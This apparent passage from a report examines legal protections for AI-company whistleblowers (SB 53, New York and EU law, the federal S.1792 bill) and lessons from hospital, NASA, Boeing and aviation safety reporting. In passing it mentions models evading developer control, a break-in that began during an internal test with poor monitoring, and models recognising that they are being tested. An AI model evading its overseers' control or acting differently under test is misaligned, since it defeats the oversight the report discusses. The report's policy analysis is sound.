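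The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November. The public still lacks the facts that would decide the dispute:

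- what the three told Greenblatt and METR, and whether any of it was confidential
- which written rules applied on the days when they said it
- whether their managers had approved the contacts
- whether OpenAI has treated similar conduct in the same way outside its safety teams

OpenAI could settle some of this from its records. For example, they should show when Wang made her request to the IT department and when she messaged the executive. If those dates match her account, the email is a poor reason to dismiss her, though OpenAI might have others. The contents of deleted messages will be harder to establish.

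### Secrecy and the fear of reporting

OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality even against people who mean well. A model's design may cost billions of dollars to develop, and a rival or foreign government that obtained it could build a similar model with weaker safeguards. A safety researcher who shares one detail may not know which other details an outsider already has. If anyone could excuse a leak by citing safety, the company would have no workable confidentiality rule and would probably tell its safety staff much less.

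Leaks could also make companies less willing to admit outside evaluators, who can't do their work unless the company trusts them with secrets. The researchers themselves thought the leak to The Information had harmed safety work. OpenAI had another reason for alarm that month, when one of its engineers was arrested on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Companies also don't usually publish the details of a dismissal, because doing so can harm the employee and reveal the information they are trying to protect.

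OpenAI has given its remaining staff little help in deciding what is safe to say. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says he lost it over how he did so. His former colleagues do not know which of his statements went too far, so their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. An evaluator who receives only cautious answers may never learn which questions to ask. Three weeks before the dismissals, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Koch and his co-writers argue that OpenAI then punished people for allegedly sharing information with those evaluators. They campaign for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR, but Korbak's account supports their argument.

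In the earlier example, independent experts had raised the engineer's expected benefit from reporting to $120,000, against an expected cost of $100,000. If the engineer read about the dismissals and raised their estimate of the chance of retaliation from 10% to 15%, the expected cost would rise to $150,000, and the engineer would stay silent again. This would be true even if OpenAI had been right to dismiss all three, because the engineer could not tell that from what the company has said.

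The size of the effect at OpenAI is unknown. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of its employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests many felt able to disagree openly before the dismissals. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but the three are not neutral, and frightened colleagues may be the most likely to contact them.

The whistleblowing policies might not have helped the three, who say they were doing their jobs rather than blowing the whistle. A policy that protects formal reports to a hotline or a regulator may not cover a conversation with an outside researcher. Safety staff have many such conversations and need to know in advance which ones are allowed.

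OpenAI could make that line much clearer without giving up its secrets. It could list what staff may discuss with each outside organisation, name a person who can approve exceptions within a day, and record each approval. Before dismissing someone on the safety team over how they handled information, it could put the accusation in writing and let an arbitrator acceptable to both sides see the evidence in private. The arbitrator could then tell staff whether the employee had broken a rule that existed at the time, without revealing the secret. If OpenAI's case against the three is as strong as it says, it could offer them such a review now.

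## What the law protects when an employee speaks out

An American company can usually dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws limit that power, but most protect only people who report illegal acts. The engineer in the earlier example, who found that a monitoring system missed a tenth of the relevant tests, may have found a problem that was dangerous but not illegal.

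Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet". Legislators can protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law, or they can make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, and California has done some of both.

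### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either of the following, or use a contract to prevent the report:

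- The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but does not have to be right.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. An employee who tests whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably does not. The definition also leaves out contractors.

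A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time would not meet this definition. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so many of the objections employees raise to military contracts fall outside the definition.

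An employee may find it easier to report a breach of the transparency rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks a promise in its framework now breaks state law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. But a company can protect itself by promising very little. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

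SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report. These duties go beyond some of the voluntary policies described earlier, but SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator.

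Under SB 53, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI would need strong evidence for that explanation under SB 53, although her concerns might not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

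Under SB 53, a court can also issue a temporary order against the company before the case ends. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can recover their legal fees, but the law sets no specific fine for retaliation and does not mention lost shares.

### California's older law

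Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in any job, at public and private employers, according to *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a staff notice from the state university CSUDH. They can report a problem to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. The law sets no minimum number of deaths and also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal conduct. According to Shouse Law Group, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per act. That would hardly deter a large AI company, but employees can also sue for their losses.

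Section 1102.5 requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking a law or regulation. SB 53 makes that requirement easier to meet, and states that employees its own protections do not cover can still report breaches of it under section 1102.5. A product engineer who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework therefore has some protection. If the engineer discovers a danger that the framework does not mention and no other law forbids, neither law protects the engineer.

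### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, under section 1102.5 and other California laws on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) alleges that he repeatedly warned managers that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could help people make bombs or biological weapons and discriminated between racial groups. It says that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, called AI safety "useless" and fired Kim on 15 September 2025, the week he was due to present his work to the company's leaders. Kim's lawyers blame Ba and say that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing.

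These are one side's allegations. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, and no court had yet tested the claims, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*.

Because section 1102.5 concerns illegal conduct, Kim's lawyers have to connect each danger to an existing law. For weapons, they cite a federal law on giving people instructions for making them. That argument looks difficult, because the law applies when the recipient intends violence, and a chatbot company rarely knows what a particular user intends. The lawyers also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, which may be easier to support because they can compare xAI's public claims with Kim's test results. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe that xAI broke the law, but his warning about biological weapons would have been just as important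 if no law covered the danger.

California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim lost his job. If the law had been in force then, it might have covered his warnings about weapons, at least those he made after joining the safety team full-time in July 2025. It would probably not have covered his complaints about discrimination, because discrimination does not count as a catastrophic risk.

### New York's stronger general law

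New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has no section protecting employees. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment signed in March 2026 removed such a section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal earlier. The final text leaves employees' rights under other laws intact.

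One of those laws, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, already fills much of the gap. It protects anyone who reports a practice they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal (New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It covers former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and sets no minimum number of victims. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The law waives this step in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably believes the supervisor knows and will not act.

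A product engineer in New York who finds a legal but dangerous gap in monitoring may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The engineer would still need to explain the specific danger, since a general fear of superintelligence would probably not be enough.

### Europe's rules since August 2026

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act the same day (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, European Commission,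 2026).

The directive covers far more people than SB 53. In a guide written before the August date, Koivula and Koch list contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former workers and shareholders among those it protects. The directive also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. People qualify if they work in the EU or have a contract under EU law, whatever their citizenship. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees can use this channel, go directly to a public authority, or do both.

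The directive protects employees who go to the press if an earlier report brought no adequate action within the deadline, usually three months. It also protects those who go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or collusion. If the company then punishes the employee, it must prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the disclosure.

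The AI Office has its own reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It aims to give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

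Protection under the directive still depends mainly on a breach of law, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. For example, Koivula and Koch write that an employee could report inadequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk. They think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This uncertainty matters because the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test. National laws also vary, and in 2024 the Commission found faults in how several countries had implemented the directive.

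### The federal bill and securities law

The United States has no federal law written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still in committee. Twenty-two groups support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

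The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. Someone who proved retaliation could get their job back, compensation and double back pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

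Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. If an engineer reported a gap in monitoring and the company held one meeting about it, the company could argue that it had responded and that the engineer had no protection. They also want the bill to state that compensation includes shares. Suppose an engineer with a $300,000 salary and $2 million in unvested shares is out of work for a year after an unlawful dismissal. Keeping the job would have brought in $2.3 million once the shares vested. If the court ignores the shares, double back pay comes to $600,000, which leaves the engineer $1.7 million worse off.

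The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal securities law, protects people who work for companies listed on a stock exchange, or for those companies' contractors, when they report shareholder fraud. If a listed AI company told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, an employee who reported the false statement might be protected even if skipping the tests was legal. If the company made no such statement, the employee's case for protection would be much weaker.

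Separately, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had impeded such reports.

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, turned to securities law over cybersecurity rather than AI. He told Mark Zuckerberg that he had tipped off the SEC, and later filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. According to his lawsuit, described in Bloomberg's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Meta dismissed him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the tip. He alleges that the company used poor performance as a pretext.

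The main laws and the federal bill differ most in whom they cover and where an employee can take a report:

| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover legal but dangerous conduct? | Where can they report outside the company? | Does it cover the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | California's attorney general or a federal authority | No |
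| California section 1102.5 | Employees in any role | No | Government and law enforcement agencies | No |
| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Public bodies, usually after telling a supervisor | No |
| EU directive | Most people who learn of a breach through work | Generally no | Public authorities | Under certain conditions |
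| S.1792 (not yet law) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Federal agencies, law enforcement and Congress | No |

### Three employees

Suppose a large AI company promises in its published framework to test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons before release. The company skips the test for its latest model. A safety researcher in California finds out and reports it to the state's attorney general.

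SB 53 probably protects this researcher. Testing for such dangers is part of their job, the attorney general is a permitted recipient, and the company appears to have broken its own framework. The researcher does not need to show that the model is dangerous, which would be hard without the missing test. If the company had performed an equivalent test under another name, the researcher would still be protected if their mistake was reasonable. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing" in its framework, the researcher's case would be weaker, and they might have to show a specific danger. Section 1102.5 could also protect the researcher if they reasonably believe that the company broke the law.

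If an engineer at the same company gives the same documents to a newspaper, neither California law protects that disclosure, even when the documents are genuine and the public badly needs to know. The company could dismiss the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement and perhaps sue. An earlier report to a government agency could be protected, but the later leak would not be. The federal bill would not change this. If the engineer worked in France, the EU directive might apply, but only if the disclosure met its conditions for going public.

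A freelance security tester in Germany finds that an AI company has left a powerful general-purpose model poorly protected against theft, and reports a suspected breach of the AI Act to a public authority in October 2026. The directive covers contractors, so if the company then cancels the tester's contract, it has to prove that it had another reason. An innocent explanation would be easier to give if the company let the contract expire. The tester could also report through the AI Office's tool, but Koivula and Koch expect reports through national authorities to carry the strongest protection. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect an independent contractor in California who made a similar report to the attorney general.

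### Trade secrets and narrow coverage

AI companies can legitimately object to laws that would let employees disclose whatever they think the public should know, because the companies need to protect their model designs. A document about a skipped test may also describe how the model works, and a court cannot make it secret again once a newspaper has published it.

This objection is much weaker when an employee reports to a government agency in confidence. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before sharing the reports with other parts of government. Federal law already protects people from trade secret liability when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official. However, Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality.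 An engineer relying on it should get legal advice and leave out technical details the agency does not need.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. These positions were on the whole bill, so they do not show what each organization thought of its whistleblower section.

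Campaigners for whistleblowers think the protections are too narrow. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights, but objects that it could leave out people who discover a danger while working outside the safety team. Gitau and colleagues say the federal bill could likewise leave out researchers at independent organisations that test models under unpaid partnerships. They also want the bill to cover reports of broken state AI laws, and public disclosure when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent.

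Legislators could protect more people who report without expanding the list of places they can report to. The risk to a company's secrets is much the same whether a product engineer or a safety researcher sends a document to the attorney general, so there is little reason to protect only the researcher. Protecting disclosures to the press carries a greater risk and needs stricter conditions. The EU's three-month wait is one such condition, but it is slightly longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two Astra releases, so a company could release a new model before the wait ends. An exception for imminent danger is therefore essential, but an employee who uses it must correctly predict, under pressure, whether a court will later agree that the danger was imminent.

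Even California's protection may not last. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress did this without passing a substitute such as S.1792, safety researchers in California could lose their protection for reporting dangers that don't break any law.

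## How distrust affects safety work

Protecting people who report dangers makes a company safer only if they do report them. Employees who distrust their leaders may decide not to, and the leaders may then release a model without hearing about a fault that their staff have seen. But distrust could also make a company safer, because employees who don't accept a reassuring summary may read the logs, rerun the tests and find mistakes that trusting colleagues would have missed.

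### From distrust to silence and back

Suppose the staff of an AI company come to believe that managers punish people who bring bad news. They report fewer faults, so the leaders think the models are working well and keep to the release schedule. When a fault that several people knew about causes an incident, the leaders look for someone to blame. The staff conclude that they were right to keep quiet, and even fewer of them report the next fault. This cycle can continue without anyone acting in bad faith, since a chief executive who hears no complaints has reason to feel confident.

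A modest change in each person's willingness to speak can have a large effect. Suppose five people see the same fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%, so the leaders hear of the fault 97% of the time. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, all five stay silent 59% of the time and the leaders hear of it only 41% of the time. In general, if *n* people see a fault and each reports it with probability *p*, the leaders hear of it with probability

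1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A company with ten such faults a year would miss about one every three years at the higher rate of reporting, and about six a year at the lower rate. If each person had only a 10% chance of speaking up, 33 people would have to see each fault to restore the 97% chance that someone reports it.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the five people decide separately. They often share a manager and have seen the same colleague lose a job. Suppose that in half of a company's teams the manager welcomes bad news and each member reports a fault 90% of the time, while in the other half each member reports it 10% of the time. The average reporting rate is still 50%, but leaders hear of about 70% of faults instead of 97%. If the five people follow one another so closely that either all of them report a fault or none does, the figure falls to 50%, and adding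 more witnesses does not help.

### Checking what leaders say

The effect of distrust on safety work depends on what employees distrust. An engineer who doubts a test result may check it more carefully, but may not speak up if they expect to be punished for saying it is wrong. The invented figures below show how these two beliefs combine when a launch summary contains a serious mistake.

| Employee | Chance of finding the mistake | Chance of reporting it | Chance that leaders hear of it |
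|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the summary and the managers | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Doubts the summary and fears the managers | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Doubts the summary but does not fear the managers | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Employees who doubt the company's claims and fear unfair treatment know at least as much about its problems as either of the other two groups, but they are the least useful to it. A company would therefore want its staff to doubt its claims while trusting it to treat them fairly.

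Research on gas workers gives some reason to take distrust seriously. In *The role of distrust in offshore safety performance*, Conchie and Donald (2006) surveyed 203 people who worked on British offshore gas installations about their workmates, supervisors, offshore managers, contractors and operating company. Distrust predicted safety performance better than trust did. Attitudes towards offshore managers were the best predictor across the industry, but attitudes towards contractors and workmates were better predictors within installations. The survey cannot establish cause, since workers who have seen accidents may come to distrust the people in charge.

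In another paper, Conchie and Donald drew on interviews and earlier research to argue that good safety needs both trust and distrust, which is possible only if the two can co-exist. The card-sorting study of British council staff found little sign that they do, but *Explicit and implicit trust within safety culture* (2006) found that people's implicit trust and distrust, measured indirectly, tended to rise together. The researchers had not set out to test this, so the finding is tentative.

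Distrust can also hinder safety work. An engineer who reruns a colleague's test has less time to design a new one, and suspicious teams may stop sharing data, which makes every claim harder to check. Companies can get much of the benefit of checking without the suspicion by making second checks routine, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague to ask for one.

### Hospitals where better units reported more errors

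The best-known evidence on fear and reporting comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), which tested whether well-led hospital units made fewer drug errors. The results were the opposite of what Edmondson expected. Investigators from outside the study looked for errors in eight units over six months by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the units' nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied.

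The units detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and those that rated their nurse manager more highly tended to have higher rates. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the units ranked in the same order on both measures. Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, not that they made more.

Two findings support this reading. The correlation between a manager's coaching and errors was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also appeared in the charts. If good managers caused mistakes, the correlation should have been just as strong for the errors in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, also ranked the units by how openly their staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking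 closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

However, the study covered only eight units, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report was not significantly related to the error rate. Edmondson also accepted that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. Units can differ in both. If a frightened unit made 100 errors and reported 20% of them, it would record 20. An open unit that made 60 and reported 70% would record 42, so it would look about twice as dangerous even though it was safer.

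This may be why later studies seem to contradict Edmondson. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of the six studies of medication errors linked better safety attitudes with fewer errors. Several relied on nurses' own accounts of error rates, which are less reliable than an independent search of the charts. Another review, *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies and described all five results as needing qualification. In a study of psychiatric wards, for example, units with higher psychological safety restrained patients less but put them in seclusion more.

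Research on why nurses stay silent is also mixed. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a survey of 576 South Korean nurses that compared five aspects of teamwork with error reporting. Good communication was associated with more reporting, but nurses' ratings of their team's leadership made no significant difference. The review also describes a survey of 2,216 American nurses, in which teams with more trust missed less of the care patients needed, although trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

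People can also believe that their leaders care about safety and still expect to be punished for mistakes. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices toward Patient Safety among nurses in health centers* reports that 91% of 307 nurses said management supported patient safety and 77% said it responded to errors punitively, so at least two-thirds must have said both. An AI company that asks its staff only whether leaders take safety seriously could get an excellent score and still hear about very few mistakes.

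According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson saw openness as a feature of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of whole hospitals. A good team leader at an AI company might therefore keep hearing about faults even if the team distrusts the chief executive. Whether the leader passes those reports on depends on whom the leader trusts.

### How NASA's managers lost touch with their engineers

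In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and described how engineers' worries didn't reach the people running the mission.

Analysts spotted the strike on film the day after launch and asked for military images of the wing. Two more requests followed. Managers asked who wanted the images instead of whether they were needed, and never obtained any. The engineers assessing the damage sent their request through their own department, which they found more comfortable than going to the mission's managers. This made the request look like a technical wish rather than an urgent need. When the engineers heard the answer was no, they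 didn't realise the managers hadn't meant it as a final reply to them.

NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but this time managers in effect required them to prove it was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures. Some engineers later told investigators that they had not pressed harder because they feared ridicule from managers and colleagues. Managers said after the accident that anyone with a safety concern had been obliged to raise it. The board answered that leaders had at least as much of a duty to create ways for engineers to be heard, and that managers had missed the concerns partly by "not asking or listening".

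The failure came partly from silence and partly from people at NASA believing reassuring claims too easily. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had gradually stopped seeing it as a serious threat. A trusted expert told them this strike would only mean extra maintenance, and nobody in management questioned the claim. The engineers' software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted the result because they thought the software overestimated damage. A little more distrust of the reassuring claims might have saved the crew. The board concluded that another shuttle could conceivably have rescued them if managers had established the damage within the first week.

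Good news also reached more people than bad news. An engineer at another NASA centre used a simulator to test a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group but showed the worst result only to his managers and a few selected engineers.

NASA's leaders did not know how far their safety culture had drifted from their own description of it. According to the Columbia board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's first briefings described an agency in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board found that this "did not reflect reality". Safety offices still depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority.

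At an AI company, a comparable moment would come when a tester sees a strange result shortly before a launch and asks for another week to investigate. If the tester must first prove that the model is dangerous, the request will usually fail, because the tester needs the extra week to find that proof.

### Boeing's distrusted reporting system

Boeing had a formal reporting system, training and a written commitment to safety when an expert panel examined the company after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the panel on orders from Congress. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

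The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing encouraged its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's preferred reporting system, would keep them anonymous. Some managers who decided pay and promotions could also investigate reports from their own chain of command. Employees who filed reports did not consistently learn the outcome.

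Most of Boeing's employees still spoke up, though, and preferred to tell their own manager about a problem, which fits Edmondson's view that openness is local. But the panel could not verify that anyone recorded these conversations or resolved the concerns systematically. One manager might know about a loose part and another about a similar one elsewhere, without anyone in the company seeing the pattern.

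Some Boeing employees approve designs and witness tests on the regulator's behalf. Like an AI company's testers, they check products that their employer wants to sell. Boeing had reorganised this group to protect its independence. The panel thought the change had helped but still allowed retaliation through salaries and the ranking used to decide who goes on unpaid leave. Some of the employees also said their assignments had been changed without their asking after they raised concerns.

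The panel worked mainly from interviews, so its report is better evidence of how distrust arose than of how common it was. The panel also did not investigate whether silence had caused any particular accident. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call that foreshadowed the crash of another airline's plane near Washington about six weeks later. United had shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The crash killed 92 people and led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The pilots' association AOPA says NASA runs the system instead of the regulator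 to keep the people who report lapses separate from the people who punish them.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it can avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The regulator has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

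Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. NASA removes the pilot's name, returns the identifying strip as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. The regulator may still record that the pilot broke a rule.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Not all of that growth is due to immunity, because online forms have made reporting easier and the number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

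Sudden changes in the rules are better evidence. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports, and by 1998 the authority was receiving half as many as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament made reports confidential and barred prosecutions based on them. Reports of flight safety problems then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's account in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The same law made reporting compulsory, so immunity was only one possible cause of the rise. The earlier fall is easier to interpret, because it followed the loss of confidentiality.

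The Netherlands had a similar experience after a 1998 incident in which a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon of FlightGlobal wrote that controllers then filed 50% fewer reports. Even without punishment, the prospect of a trial evidently frightened the controllers' colleagues.

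Denmark also provides an example of reporting working as it should. Recorded runway incursions by private pilots, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003. The authority traced most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout and campaigned for greater care, and the figure fell to nine by 2006.

An AI company could offer its staff similar immunity. It would agree not to dismiss or demote an engineer who, for example, accidentally left a model under test connected to the internet and told an independent body within ten days. It could still punish someone who skipped a test on purpose. The immunity would protect people who report their own mistakes, but not someone who accuses an executive. Whistleblowing policies, such as the revised one that OpenAI (2026) published in January, protect people who raise concerns.

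### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When an aircraft enters the wrong runway, investigators can usually work out why, and engineers can then repaint the markings. AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, so they may learn of a danger from a report without learning how to fix it. The burden of proof also matters more when nobody understands the cause, because neither a tester who says the model is dangerous nor a manager who says it is safe can prove it, and the decision will go against whoever has to.

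Harm from AI may also spread much further than harm from a plane crash. Airlines can learn from one aircraft's close call before others crash, but a company that gives the same model to millions of people at once may have no time to learn from the first failure. Stolen model weights could spread beyond the company's control. Pilots also have a personal reason to report danger because they usually share it with their passengers, while a faulty model puts an AI engineer in no more danger than anyone else.

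Staff at AI companies also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Pilots largely agree that two aircraft should not be on the same runway, but if a model recognises that it is being tested, one researcher may call it a near miss and another may call it normal behaviour for a capable model. Even Denmark's aviation authority listed "What is unsafe?" among the weaknesses of incident reporting. At an AI company, more reports could lead to more arguments, and distrust could grow even though everybody speaks freely, because an employee may take a manager's honest disagreement as proof of bad faith.

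Removing names from reports also protects people less in a small group. A pilot's report is one of about 100,000 a year, but an engineer who is one of three people aware of a fault could be identified without a name. If an AI company destroyed its original reports, as NASA does, it would also destroy the evidence that it had known about a danger.

### What is known about AI companies

There is good evidence that fear and contracts have kept some AI employees quiet, and that distrust has led others to resign. No published study has measured whether teams that distrust their leaders find more or fewer faults, or have more incidents.

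Research on the subject is only beginning. *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks junior staff at AI safety organisations to complete a four-minute survey about speaking up in front of eminent colleagues. Its hypothesis is that prestige silences people even where everyone shares the same goals. If so, a company could lose information without anyone distrusting its leaders.

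Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about the poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, so the case is not a simple example of distrust keeping employees silent. It resembles the point in the Columbia case when managers heard a request and turned it down. Even a company with perfect psychological safety could have had the same break-in if its leaders still refused to slow the tests.

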